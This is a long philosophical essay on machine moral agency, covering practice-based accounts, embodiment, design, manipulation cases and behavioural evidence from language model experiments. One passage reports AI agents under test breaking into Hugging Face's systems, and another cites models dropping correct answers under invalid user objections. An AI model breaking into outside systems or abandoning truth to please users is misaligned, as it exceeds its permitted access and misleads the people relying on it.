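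Fleig-Goldstein stays closer to behaviour. In his test, an experimenter makes a goal harder to achieve and sees whether the system changes what it does to compensate. The difficulty matters because a vegan who keeps to her diet in both Portland and Berlin shows little about her commitment, since both cities make it easy. The early language model GPT-3, for example, would often agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if a user told it so, while its successor GPT-4 held to the right answer, which Fleig-Goldstein counts as a sign of a limited commitment to rational norms. A long enough list of stored answers could pass this kind of test too, but nobody could write one that covered every change an experimenter might make. Passing many varied tests is therefore good evidence that the system is doing something other than looking up answers.

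Looking inside the machine would provide more direct evidence, but these writers disagree about how feasible that is. Gudmunsen thinks intentional states are much easier to investigate than consciousness, because most theories tie them to a system's structure or history, which people can study. Fleig-Goldstein is more pessimistic. He cites work on methods for detecting whether a language model takes a statement to be true. These methods failed when researchers merely negated the statement.

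## The view that moral agency depends on our practices of holding responsible

Functionalists, defenders of the standard view and writers such as Semler disagree about which features make something a moral agent, but they all assume that some set of features does. Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop looking for those features and ask instead how far we should include machines in practices where people normally treat one another as moral agents, such as blaming, apologising and sharing responsibility for a task.

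### A proposal to change the question

One of their reasons is that the parties often mean different things by the same words. The machine-ethics researchers Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, for example, hold that a machine doesn't need free will to do the right thing and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, but would need free will to be responsible. Someone who denies that machines are moral agents because they lack free will may agree with the Andersons about everything except what "moral agent" means.

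Behdadi and Munthe's other reason is that the dispute does not help anyone make practical decisions. A machine that learns may do harm that its makers could not have predicted. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers are not responsible for such harm, and if the machine isn't responsible either, nobody is. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Several have proposed dividing the responsibility among designers, users and investors, and some add that this works only if those people agree to accept it. Whether they ought to accept it is a moral question that would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of moral agency.

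The diagnosis is largely right, but the usual way to deal with an ambiguous term is to say which meaning one intends. The machine's capacities also remain relevant when the question changes. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program keeps giving late appointments to patients who speak little English, and a committee has to decide whether to hold the program responsible alongside the staff. The committee would want to know whether the program can give a true account of what it did, whether criticism would change its behaviour, and whether blaming it would let the managers escape blame. The first two questions are about what the program can do. Behdadi and Munthe accept that such capacities may matter, but they would treat them as moral reasons for or against including the machine.

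### Where to draw the line

Behdadi and Munthe leave open what they call the demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to keep machines out of these practices may also exclude some people who belong in them, while one loose enough to include all those people may also include machines that we have no moral reason to include. For example, requiring participants to be able to explain their reasons could exclude a woman who has lost her speech after a stroke. Requiring only that they change their behaviour when somebody objects would include a music app that stops playing a song when the user presses a button.

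Lists of necessary conditions face the same difficulty. Changing the question does not avoid it but may make it less severe, because we can include a machine in some practices and not others. For instance, we might accept its explanation of a mistake without accepting its promises. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that very advanced learning machines might be like children, whom we treat as more responsible as they grow up.

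They also argue for caution. If we have to risk a mistake, they think it is better to treat something as a moral agent when it is not one than to exclude a real moral agent. Let *p* be the probability that a machine is a moral agent, *E* the cost of wrongly excluding it, and *I* the cost of wrongly including it. Somebody who wants to minimise the expected cost should include the machine if

*pE* > (1 − *p*)*I*, or equivalently *p* > *I*/(*I* + *E*)

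If wrongly excluding a machine is four times as bad as wrongly including it, a probability above 20% that it qualifies is enough to include it. If wrongly including it is four times as bad, the probability has to be above 80%.

Exclusion is not obviously the worse mistake when the question is whether a machine is a moral agent. It may well be worse for moral patients, because a being that we wrongly exclude could suffer without anyone caring. But a machine that can do wrong and feels nothing would lose little if nobody blamed it, whereas blaming a machine that is not a moral agent could help its manufacturer escape blame for a dangerous product. The argument also requires an estimate of *p*, the probability that a machine is a moral agent, which nobody can estimate without some view of what moral agents are.

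A paper listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, takes inclusion further. It argues that, on a practice-focused approach, we have some reason to ascribe a degree of moral agency to every moral patient, which would include newborn babies. Treating babies as if they meant what they did might help them become responsible later. That would be a reason to treat a baby as a moral agent, but a newborn who scratches her father has still done nothing wrong.

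### Resentment and the people we exempt from it

Practice-based accounts of responsibility owe a great deal to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which McKenna and Russell count among the most influential contributions of its period to the free will debate. Philosophers were arguing about whether anyone could deserve blame if determinism were true. Strawson drew attention to reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will not resent it in the same way. Her resentment of the contempt is a response to his attitude towards her, and it expresses a demand that he show her some regard.

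Strawson distinguishes two ways in which resentment can be inappropriate. If someone steps on a woman's hand because he didn't see it or was pushed, he has an excuse for this injury, but she can still demand regard from him. If he is a small child or has lost touch with reality, she may suspend the demand itself. She then takes what Strawson calls the objective attitude and sees him as somebody to manage, treat or train. She can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but she can't really quarrel or reason with him. To the extent that people see someone in this way, they do not see him as a morally responsible agent or a member of the moral community.

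Most of us already take the objective attitude to machines. For example, people may swear at a printer that stops working, but they then look for a paper jam.

Strawson's examples do not support the view that our attitudes make something a moral agent. People suspend resentment towards the deluded man because his delusions leave him unable to take part in ordinary relationships, which is a fact about him. Strawson also points out that we sometimes take the objective attitude to ordinary adults, perhaps to escape the strain of being involved with them. For example, a manager might stop resenting a rude employee by thinking of him as a problem to handle, but he can still wrong her while she thinks of him this way. His moral agency therefore depends on whether the objective attitude is appropriate, which depends on what he is like.

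### How machines appear to us

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, relies more heavily on how others seem to us. He argues that we never observe other people's mental states directly, so in practice, even in court, we ascribe agency and responsibility according to how people appear. He calls these "virtual" agency and responsibility. If a robot appeared to be conscious, rational and free, he argues, we should hold it virtually responsible whether or not it had those capacities. Any blame or punishment would also be virtual, so a punished robot would only need to look unhappy. He suspects, however, that punishing robots would make society less humane.

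Unlike the as-if approach, which can keep mental states as a requirement, Coeckelbergh's proposal leaves open what is going on inside the machine. It also differs from Floridi and Sanders's view because it keeps the traditional human model of moral agency and asks only that a machine appear to fit it. In 2009 he thought that no existing robot did, and that people should therefore blame the designers and users.

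In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) takes a similar approach to moral standing. He shifts attention from a being's properties to its relations with us and to what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral status at all. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) add that his approach also gives a role to language. For instance, a family that calls its robot "she" might find it easier to feel grateful to the robot than a family that calls it "it".

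Coeckelbergh is right that we have to judge others by what we can observe, but whether the wife on the cliff murdered her husband does not depend on how things looked. Coeckelbergh himself says that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others. Suppose a jury convicts a driver of deliberately running a man over, and hidden-camera footage later shows the driver having a seizure. The obvious reason to prefer the new account is that it is closer to what happened. Coeckelbergh could reply that the footage is only another appearance, but he would then have to explain why it should replace the old one.

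### A cause of blame or a condition of agency

Practice-based views seem to offer a defence of superficial features, because these features can affect how people respond. Two machines might run the same program on a hospital ward, one with a face and a gentle voice and the other a grey box on wheels. If each skips a patient's medicine to finish its round sooner, the patient's family might well resent the machine with the face and report the box for repair. The face would then affect whom the family blamed and perhaps whether they thought to complain to the manufacturer. But both machines made the same decision for the same reason, so it is hard to believe that one wronged the patient while the other merely malfunctioned.

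Whether the face could be a necessary condition depends on what the practice-based view claims. With *M* as before, let *H* mean "people hold it responsible" and *A* "it is appropriate to hold it responsible". The view could be either of these:

- *Mx* ↔ *Hx*
- *Mx* ↔ *Ax*

On one version of this view, moral agents are whatever people actually hold responsible. Being held responsible is then necessary for moral agency. A face can lead people to hold something responsible, but it isn't necessary, because people readily blame the unknown author of an anonymous letter. On another version, moral agents are whatever it is appropriate to hold responsible. A face then matters only if it helps make blame appropriate, and someone would have to explain how it does. On both versions, showing that a feature causes people to attribute moral agency does not show that moral agents must have it.

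The version that relies on what people actually do also has trouble explaining why the last survivor of a plague does wrong if she tortures a dog for fun, since nobody is left to blame her. A defender could say that other people would blame her if they were there. But they would blame her because she knew what she was doing and did it anyway, so the explanation again depends on what she is like.

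### Whether everyone could be wrong

A realist about moral status holds that there are correct answers about who has it, whatever people believe. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2013) defends realism about both moral status and consciousness. He imagines a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress when its owner mistreats it for poor work, and asks whether it is really suffering and whether the treatment is wrong. Torrance describes a "social-relationist" as someone who thinks these questions have no correct answers beyond the attitudes that a society comes to accept. He replies that a whole society could be mistaken. It might spend scarce resources on the apparent needs of machines that feel nothing, or ignore machines that are suffering greatly.

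To support this, he imagines future robots holding a conference on whether humans are conscious. A human in the audience would hardly accept that the answer depended on what the robots agreed. The example is persuasive about consciousness but less decisive about moral agency, because holding someone responsible is partly something that other people do. Still, if the robots agreed that humans could not do wrong, a man in the audience who had cheated his sister would have no reason to think that he hadn't wronged her.

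Torrance is mainly concerned with moral patients, but he says mistakes about agency matter too. If we attribute too much responsibility to machines, we may overlook the people who designed, commissioned and used them, and if we attribute too little, we may deny the machines credit they deserve.

Societies have wrongly excused moral agents and wrongly held non-agents responsible. English law long presumed that a wife who committed certain crimes in her husband's presence had acted under his coercion, but a woman who willingly robbed her neighbour while her husband watched had still wronged the neighbour. Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children, but this did not make the pigs wrongdoers. If moral agents were simply whatever a society holds responsible, these societies would have been right by definition.

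### Criticising a practice by its purpose

Practice theorists can reply that a practice may fail by its own standards. Strawson thought that our whole framework of reactive attitudes neither needs nor permits an external justification, but he left plenty of room for criticism within it. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* discusses, without endorsing, an interpretation on which nobody can challenge an entire practice using notions that the practice creates. Even if that interpretation is correct, it does not rule out challenging a particular exclusion from the practice. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as partly a consequentialist, and a reading like hers naturally raises the question of whether excluding someone serves the purpose of holding people responsible.

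If part of that purpose is to demand regard from those who can understand the demand and act on it, that explains the mistakes. The wife could understand that her neighbour objected to being robbed, so her marriage was no reason to exempt her. Trying the pigs was pointless because they could not understand the charge.

A critic might answer that the rule about wives had a different purpose, such as preserving husbands' authority, and served it well. The practice theorist can reply that preserving that authority was not a purpose of holding people responsible, and that a practice that only kept wives obedient would be a different practice. Strawson gives this reply some support, because he thinks a demand for regard is part of what resentment is.

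Holding people responsible may also have several purposes, and which machines belong in the practice may depend on the purpose. A delivery company could give its robots faces that look remorseful when customers shout at them. If the practice only had to comfort angry customers, the robots' faces would be a good reason to include them. If the purpose is to demand regard from something that can understand the demand, the faces are irrelevant and might distract customers from holding the company responsible.

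The best version of the practice-based view therefore requires a capacity much like Semler's responsiveness to moral reasons. The practice theorist thinks this capacity matters because of what blame is for, and Semler because moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons. The practice-based explanation works better for accountability than for wrongdoing. Strawson would probably have us at least partly suspend resentment towards Lennie, but Semler thinks Lennie still does wrong.

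## Whether a body, a human-like origin or freedom from design is required

A friendly face does not make a robot a moral agent, but its body and origin are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Every person who has been blamed for something had a body, grew from a human embryo and was not designed by an engineer. Several writers have argued that one or another of these features is necessary for moral agency.

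### DeBaets's four requirements

DeBaets holds that a moral agent must have a body, learn, show empathy and aim at the good. She requires a body because a moral agent has to make a real difference to the physical world. A body gives the agent somewhere to act from and lets it respond to the consequences of its decisions. The agent must also be able to learn from its mistakes and successes and take in new facts. A simple machine might learn only to follow its rules more accurately, while a more advanced one might rewrite the rules, which she compares to the beginnings of virtue. Empathy lets the agent recognise that others have thoughts and needs, but this supports requiring only an ability to detect those needs and give them weight. She thinks no machine will pursue the good unless somebody designs it to, and that it must also want to be moral.

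Her reasons for requiring learning explain how an agent gets better at morality, not what makes it a moral agent. The man with severe memory loss who keeps a stranger's wallet will never learn from what he did, but he has still wronged the owner.

The requirement to aim at the good combines a claim about the agent's history, that it was designed to be moral, with a claim about its desires. The historical claim cannot be true of every moral agent, because no engineer designed human beings to be moral. It might not even be true of every moral machine. If engineers built a robot to sort parcels, and it came to care about the people around it through some accident of its training, the accident would be no reason to deny that it cared.

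A different problem with the claim about desire is that a burglar may have no wish to be good. DeBaets counts an immoral act as a failure of the good, so she can accept that the burglar does wrong. But then a moral agent only has to be able to pursue the good, whether or not it wants to.

### What counts as a body

The body need not resemble a human one. DeBaets allows a machine to decide in one place and act in another, as when a program in Leeds steers surgical instruments in Cardiff. She also allows one agent to decide and act in several places at once, as a network of traffic signals might. She requires only a close link between a particular decision-maker and particular concrete actions, because she thinks morality "cannot solely be virtual if it is to be real".

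It is unclear how strictly to read the requirement that a moral agent have a body. Suppose a program transfers a widow's savings to a stranger. If a body has to be a robot or something like one, the program cannot be a moral agent, although a robot that took the same money from her kitchen drawer might be. She loses the same amount either way, so it is not clear why the method should matter. Software can already do harm without a robot body. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes how AI agents it was testing that July broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The break-in does not show that those agents could do wrong, however, because a flood can also damage a company's computers.

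If requiring a body means only that an agent must be able to affect the world, software easily meets the requirement. Gudmunsen points out that even a program is physically embodied in the hardware that runs it. But a thermostat also has a physical body and can affect the world, so this version of the requirement excludes almost nothing.

DeBaets might say that an agent's effects have to reach beyond the virtual world, but the effects of most wrongs that people commit through computers do. A man might spend months pretending online to love a lonely woman, purely for his own amusement. He wrongs her without touching her or her money, and it makes no difference to the wrong that he only sent text.

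A more promising reading starts from her remark that an agent must have a recognisable place from which its decisions and actions arise. To say that a machine did wrong, we have to be able to say which machine it was. Bodies usually settle this for people, but it can be unclear for software. If a company runs a thousand copies of a sales program, one copy deceives a customer, and that night all the copies pool what they have learned, it is not obvious whether the wrongdoer is the one copy or the program as a whole, or whether the wrongdoer still exists the next morning. A body would not remove this difficulty, because a thousand robots that pooled their memories every night would raise the same question. The agent needs an identity that lasts long enough for somebody to attribute the action to it.

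### Vulnerability and concepts

Someone might instead argue that only a being with a body can be hurt, and that a being with nothing to lose could never understand what its victims lose. This is a better reason than DeBaets gives, because it connects the body with something a moral agent has to grasp. But having a body is not enough to have something to lose. Nothing is at stake for a crash-test dummy when its body breaks. A program without a robot body might have something at stake if it had goals that others could frustrate. Semler and Véliz disagree about whether a program can have goals in the relevant sense and whether having them requires feeling, and they would disagree in the same way about a robot.

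It is also not obvious that wrongdoing requires a body. Thomas Aquinas and many other Christian theologians held that angels have no bodies and that some of them sinned. People can understand this story without believing in angels, and those who find it incredible do not usually object that the sinners had no bodies. The story is only modest evidence, because a defender of embodiment can answer that it merely seems to make sense. Still, it gives the defender some reason to explain where the contradiction is.

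Another argument for requiring a body is that moral agents need concepts that can only be learned through one. Children learn what "heavy" and "fragile" mean partly by lifting and dropping things, so a program that had never handled anything might not really know what an injury is. However, a woman paralysed from birth can know that it is wrong to push a man down the stairs, although she has never pushed anybody. She can see and hear, so concepts may still require some contact with the world. A camera and a microphone would provide some contact, and whether they provide enough depends on what having a concept involves.

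Even if someone needs a body to acquire moral concepts, they may not need one to keep them. Suppose an accident destroyed all of a man's body except his brain, and doctors kept the brain alive and connected it to a loudspeaker. If he used the loudspeaker to betray a friend's secret, he would wrong the friend. The argument from concepts therefore supports, at most, a condition about an agent's history.

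### Whether designed things have purposes of their own

DeBaets thinks that a machine can be a moral agent only if its makers aim it at the good, whereas Johnson thinks that having makers is enough to rule out moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe quote her as writing that computers, however independently they behave, will be "the products (direct or indirect) of human behavior". She accepts that computers have intentionality, but says that their designers put it there and that it is related to the machines' functions. On this view, a machine's apparent aims really belong to the people who made it.

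Johnson's claim that an artifact's aims come from its designers is right about a corkscrew but less convincing about a machine that does something its designers never wanted. Suppose a hospital buys a program to fill every appointment, and the program begins to leave frail patients off the list because they often cancel. If the program aims to avoid frail patients, that aim is not the designers', since nobody at the company intended it. If the program has no aims at all, that is because it lacks mental states, and Johnson's separate argument for that conclusion does not depend on who made the program. Similarly, a couple might have a daughter because they want help on the farm, but when she lies to a neighbour, she does so for her own purposes.

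Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, focus on the designer's obligations. They consider one machine whose fixed table controls everything it does, and another that can rewrite its entire table and has its own versions of learning and intentionality. They argue that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even for the second machine. According to Behdadi and Munthe, their reason is that the designer's constraints remain a major influence on how the machine changes.

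The designer may well remain responsible, but this does not show that the machine is innocent, because one party's responsibility does not have to reduce another's. In Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, Fagin trains boys to pick pockets and deserves much of the blame for their thefts, but the Artful Dodger is still guilty of stealing.

The same point applies to Johnson and Noorman (2014), who start from the premise that humans are, and always should be, held responsible for how autonomous machines behave. This premise is sensible for anyone who wants to stop companies from blaming their products, but it gives no reason to think that a machine is not a wrongdoer. A company could be fully answerable for the machine's behavior even if the machine were also a wrongdoer.

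### Rules that trace back to people

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, tries to state exactly when outside control prevents a machine from being a moral agent, which Hew defines as something that deserves praise or blame for what it does. Hew's first example is a mousetrap. The trap responds to a mouse without further help, but it deserves no credit because people designed, built and set it.

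The sources of a machine's rules form a chain that runs from the machine to something that supplied its rules, then to something that supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. A machine may have many such chains, because its rules may come from several places. Under Hew's criterion, the machine is not a moral agent if every chain reaches, after a finite number of steps, a human who is external to the machine and any systems between them. The humans whom the chains reach then hold all the responsibility.

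The criterion applies to learning programs as well as mousetraps. A learning program changes how it turns inputs into outputs, but it does so through a further program that a human programmer supplied in a fixed form. In evolutionary computing, where a computer breeds successive generations of solutions to a problem, a programmer specifies how the solutions grow and which of them survive. The criterion also applies to machines built by other machines, because even a chain of a thousand generations is finite and begins with a machine that humans designed.

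Hew considers whether human responsibility might fade over so many generations of machines. Hew argues that if the thousandth machine is an ordinary mousetrap, the people who started the process are as responsible for it as if they had made it by hand. This seems right when they know what the process will produce, but Hew admits that the argument is less decisive when nobody could have predicted the final machine.

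A machine could escape the criterion if one of its chains looped back on itself, so that a system supplied rules to something that then rewrote the system. Hew claims only that this was beyond the technology foreseeable at the time, not that it is impossible.

The criterion also has to be one that people can meet. Hew proposes that a sane adult is one of the suppliers of her own rules, so one of her chains is *S*₀, *S*₀, *S*₀, and so on forever, and never reaches anybody else. But she was largely born with the way her brain changes with experience, just as a learning program starts with a way of learning that it did not write. If she supplies her own rules because she can think about them and change some of them, a machine that could do the same would also supply its own rules, whoever wrote its first program. To exclude the machine, Hew would need a different reason for saying that the adult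 supplies her own rules.

### Genes and upbringing

Defenders of machine agency often reply to arguments from design that people also get their characters from outside themselves. The philosopher Thomas Powers, whom Behdadi and Munthe quote, compares a child's DNA to software and hardware, and the lessons of its upbringing to instructions from external sources. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that a condition that excludes machines because somebody designed them will fail to separate them from human beings.

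This reply succeeds against the view that a moral agent must be the original source of its own character, because nobody is. DeBaets denies that anyone is completely free and adds that a machine might be free within the limits of its design.

The reply is weaker against someone who objects specifically to design. Outside causes shape both a daughter and a machine, but only the machine's character was planned. Parents do not choose their daughter's genes to produce a particular kind of person, and she will ignore much of their advice. An engineer can keep adjusting a machine until it does what the company wants.

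### Manipulated people and designed people

As Gudmunsen explains, the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä think that a designed robot resembles a manipulated person, and so cannot be responsible even if it has every capacity that moral agents need. Gudmunsen tests this comparison against cases from the literature on free will.

In a thought experiment by Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who works hard and enjoys it. Beth, another philosopher, prefers a more varied life, so her dean hires scientists who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works just as hard as Ann and fully endorses doing so. Many readers feel that Beth is not responsible for her new habits in the way that Ann is for hers, although they now have the same psychology.

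In another of Mele's cases, a being called Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom. She knows enough about the laws of nature to foresee that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will decide thirty years later, after careful thought, to do exactly what she wants. Derk Pereboom describes neuroscientists who program a man called Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and this causes him to kill someone called White. Plum can usually control his selfishness for moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him to kill.

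Some philosophers take a hard line on these cases and say that Ernie and Plum are responsible, because responsibility depends on what an agent is like now. Harry Frankfurt takes this view of Beth as well. Others take a soft line and say that an agent's history can remove its responsibility. John Martin Fischer takes a soft line on people like Beth, whose existing values somebody has overridden, but a hard line on Ernie, who had no earlier values to override.

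Gudmunsen takes the soft line about design. He proposes that an agent is not autonomous in doing something, and cannot be responsible for it, if another agent's action is the causal source of what it does. The causal source of an action is the factor whose presence or absence correlates most reliably with whether the action occurs. He limits this condition to other agents because a distracted driver who crashes after hitting a pothole is still to blame, however reliably the pothole causes crashes.

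Gudmunsen thinks ordinary people pass this test. When a couple conceive a child, chance and evolution determine its genes, and parents and teachers are the source of only some of what it later does. Most designed machines fail, because changing the design would change nearly everything they do. But he does not think design always removes responsibility, because an engineer could set up an evolutionary process and leave it to shape the machine, and evolution is not an agent. In his later paper *Designing responsible agents*, he argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories make them much harder to build.

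His proposal has an awkward consequence, which he accepts. If a freak electrical field had changed Beth's values in exactly the same way, she would still be autonomous, because no agent would have caused the change. Suppose scientists altered one Beth and the electrical field altered another, and a year later each steals a colleague's unpublished idea. Both know that it is wrong, and both would have stopped if they had expected the colleague to find out. It is hard to see why only one of them would have wronged her colleague. The first Beth might deserve more sympathy, and we might also blame the scientists, but she still stole the idea.

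Ernie's case is similar. If he had deceived his wife for years and then learned about Diana, his wife would probably be furious with Diana, but she would be unlikely to conclude that he had never done anything wrong.

### Control over one's own standards

Gudmunsen quotes the philosopher Bartek Chomanski on artificial servants whose makers program them to find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. Even a determined servant would probably never choose another life. This is disturbing, but people can be in much the same position without a designer. A girl who grows up in an isolated sect, for example, may find it almost impossible to imagine leaving. If another servant from the same factory could seriously question whether it should obey, and could refuse when it had good reason, we would have much less cause to call it a mere instrument of its makers.

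This suggests that the worry about design is about whether an agent can examine the standards it acts on and change them for good reasons. Some of the arguments for stricter conditions already describe abilities of this kind, without mentioning where the agent was made. Hew's loop is a way for a system to rewrite its own rules. DeBaets says a machine that only follows rules is a slave to its programming, and that a moral agent must be able to decide what to do when the rules conflict and to set them aside when the situation requires it.

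The condition has to be modest, or it will exclude everybody. People can assess one of their standards only by relying on others, and nobody chooses the standards they start with. A woman who gives up her family's contempt for foreigners may do so because her family also taught her to be fair. So it should be enough that an agent can revise some of its standards in light of the rest. The agent need not use this ability, since a bigot who could reconsider but never does is no less of a wrongdoer.

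Whether someone controls a machine now matters more to its moral agency than whether someone manufactured it. If a company rewrites a machine's standards whenever the machine refuses an order, the machine's next act looks much more like the company's than its own. Merely having the power to rewrite those standards doesn't have this effect. A man whose wife could change his mind by slipping a drug into his coffee, but never does, still makes his own decisions.

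Even in its modest form, this may be a condition of accountability and not of wrongdoing. A man's upbringing might leave him unable to question his belief that servants deserve beatings. If he beats his cook even though he knows that she is in pain and thinks he is treating her unjustly, we might hesitate over how much to blame him, but he has still wronged her.

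## What behaviour can show about a machine trained on human text

If accountability requires an agent that can revise its own standards, someone has to find out which machines can do this, and the easiest way is to ask them. A language model will readily describe its values and say what would make it give one up, but it may do so only because its training text contains many people doing the same. Behavioural markers such as these answers, like apologies, are not necessary for moral agency, but they can be evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced them.

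### The moral Turing test and the as-if approach

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described a moral Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations about morality with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The machine passes, and counts as a moral agent by this standard, if judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing. The judges don't have to agree about ethics first, because a utilitarian and a Catholic may disagree about euthanasia without either seeming like a machine for that reason.

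Passing the moral Turing test is a poor necessary condition of moral agency, because a machine could fail for irrelevant reasons. A judge might identify it by its perfect spelling or its patience with rudeness. Passing is more interesting, but it shows only that the machine talks about morality much as a person does. Semler holds that conditions of moral agency must be testable in some way, but denies that this makes the moral Turing test adequate.

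She cites a modified version of the test, published by Aharoni and colleagues in 2024, in which ChatGPT's responses to moral scenarios received higher quality ratings than human responses. This doesn't surprise her, since the model's training text contains many examples of moral reasoning. A reader can also admire advice without learning much about its source, so a printed advice column might have done well too.

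Under Johansson's as-if approach (2010), people should treat a machine that shows the usual outward signs of moral agency as if it had the underlying capacities, because people judge one another the same way.

A librarian follows a similar rule when she treats whoever presents a library card as the person named on it. The rule is sensible because few people present stolen cards. If half the cards in circulation were stolen, she would need a better rule, even though the cards would look the same as before.

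### The nurse without a degree

In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, Champagne objects to relying on outward signs and recounts a news story about a woman in Quebec. She had worked as a hospital nurse for 20 years, in several departments including the operating room. When she enrolled in a training course, an official noticed that the age linked to her licence number did not match her own. The health authority searched for evidence of a nursing degree and found none.

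Champagne argues that most people still care whether she was a real nurse, even if she did the job so well that the discovery makes no practical difference. He thinks they will likewise care whether a robot is really responsible, however well it imitates someone who is.

The story is less damaging to the as-if approach than it looks, because "real nurse" can mean either somebody with the right qualifications or somebody who knows how to nurse. Twenty years of good work cannot make her a real nurse in the first sense, but it is excellent evidence that she was one in the second. Nobody is licensed as a moral agent, and on a view like Semler's, moral agency depends on what one can do, so it is more like knowing how to nurse than like holding a degree.

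The story is more useful to people who think moral agency requires felt experience. They could say that experience is like the missing degree, because a machine might do everything well without it. But they need a separate argument that experience is necessary, because the story doesn't provide one.

Champagne also quotes the president of Quebec's order of nurses, who said that the woman "could have committed acts" with serious consequences for patients. This worry about emergencies that never arose is reasonable, because a record of good conduct is evidence mainly about the kinds of situation it includes. A chatbot may have discussed honesty with millions of people without ever being in a situation where honesty conflicted with a goal it was pursuing.

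### How much a marker is worth

To see what a marker contributes, suppose that half of 1,000 systems are moral agents, so each system starts with a 50% probability of being one. Suppose also that 90% of the moral agents show a certain marker, such as admitting a mistake unprompted, and that only 5% of the other systems do.

The marker then appears in 450 moral agents and 25 other systems. Of the 475 systems that show it, about 95% are moral agents. The marker is missing from 50 moral agents and 475 other systems, so about 10% of the systems without it are moral agents. That figure would be zero if the marker were a necessary condition.

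Now suppose engineers train all these systems on human text, and 90% of those that are not moral agents start to admit mistakes as well.

| | Moral agents with the marker | Other systems with the marker | Probability of moral agency if the marker is present | Probability if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 450 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 95% | 10% |
| After the training | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 50% | 50% |

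The moral agents behave exactly as they did before, but their behaviour no longer distinguishes them from anything else. What matters is the ratio

*P*(*B* | *M*) / *P*(*B* | ¬*M*)

where *B* means "shows the marker" and *M* means "is a moral agent". Multiplying the odds of moral agency by this ratio gives the new odds. The ratio is 18 before the training and 1 after it.

One of Champagne's examples illustrates a ratio of 1, though he uses it for a different purpose. Officials in a foreign country arrest a tourist for spying and ask him where a secret briefcase is. He says truthfully that he doesn't know. A real spy would say the same, so his answer is not evidence of either guilt or innocence.

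People make a similar mistake if they argue that a language model cannot be a moral agent because it is only repeating what humans write. In the example, training on human text lowers the probability from 95% to the original 50%, but no further. Imitation removes a reason to believe the machine is a moral agent, and anyone who thinks it is not one needs a further reason.

How much a marker shows also depends on the share of systems that are moral agents. If that share were 1%, a marker with a likelihood ratio of 18 would raise the probability of moral agency to about 15%. A second marker with the same ratio would raise it to about 77%, but only if the two were independent. If a machine learned both to apologise and to give moral reasons from the same text, the second marker may add almost no evidence.

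Nobody knows the real ratios, because there is no agreed set of machine moral agents to count. The arithmetic is useful mainly for showing that we need to ask both whether moral agents would show a marker and how often systems that are not moral agents would show it too. The second question is harder, and enthusiasts tend to overlook it.

Children also learn to apologise by copying adults, and a three-year-old's first apologies are weak evidence that she understands what she did. As she gets older, she begins to apologise for things nobody has taught her to apologise for and to argue with her parents about what is fair. Semler similarly argues that children develop a capacity to reflect critically on moral principles, and she doubts that training on patterns and human ratings could give a machine this capacity. Experiments might help to settle whether it could.

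### What experiments on language models have found

A 2023 experiment by Tanmay and colleagues, which Semler describes, gave models the Defining Issues Test. Psychologists designed this test to measure how far a person's moral reasoning has developed. Each model had to resolve a moral dilemma, rate the significance of each consideration on a list, and choose the four most important. The considerations belong to different stages in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, from self-interest through social expectations to general moral principles.

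GPT-4 reasoned at the last of Kohlberg's stages, which the researchers compared to the level of graduate students. The original ChatGPT, Llama2-Chat and PaLM-2 performed at about the level of an average adult. Semler points out that Kohlberg's theory is popular, so the training text probably includes examples of reasoning at each stage. The researchers wrote new dilemmas, but these were similar in structure to familiar ones. Semler adds that a model can name a moral reason even if that is not why it produced its answer.

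In the invented example, a high score on this test would be good evidence of moral development in a person who had never heard of Kohlberg. It is much weaker evidence in a system whose training text probably includes the theory, the test and many essays about them by graduate students.

Other experiments have looked for differences between language models and humans that similar answers can hide. In 2024, Almeida and colleagues gave language models tasks from moral psychology and found that their answers often correlated closely with human answers, but further statistical analysis showed systematic differences. Keshet, who denies that language models are morally responsible, cites a 2025 paper in which Cheung and colleagues report that the models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making.

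These results are a good reason not to substitute a model for a human volunteer or rely on its moral advice without checking it. They are weaker evidence about moral agency. A judge who gives harsher sentences before lunch is biased, and he wrongs the people he sentences. A visitor from a very different culture might also answer a psychologist's questions in systematically different ways.

An experiment on how models react to criticism is more informative. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) found that models often abandoned correct answers to difficult questions when a user objected, even if the objection was invalid. An agent that responds to reasons should treat a good objection differently from a bad one, while a system that has learned to please whoever is talking to it has less reason to. The result bears on moral agency even if the questions aren't about morality, because someone who drops any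 position under pressure is unlikely to hold on to a moral one.

Another study Semler discusses suggests a way to measure how much a model depends on familiar text. McCoy and colleagues gave models coded messages in which each letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but the models did better when the decoded message was a common phrase than when it was a grammatical sentence that people rarely write. They also sorted words better into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which appears less often in text.

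The same method could work for moral questions. Most people who understand why it is wrong to read a sister's diary can also see why it is wrong to read a lighthouse keeper's private log. If a model does well on the diary case and badly on the log case, it is probably relying on sentences about diaries in its training text.

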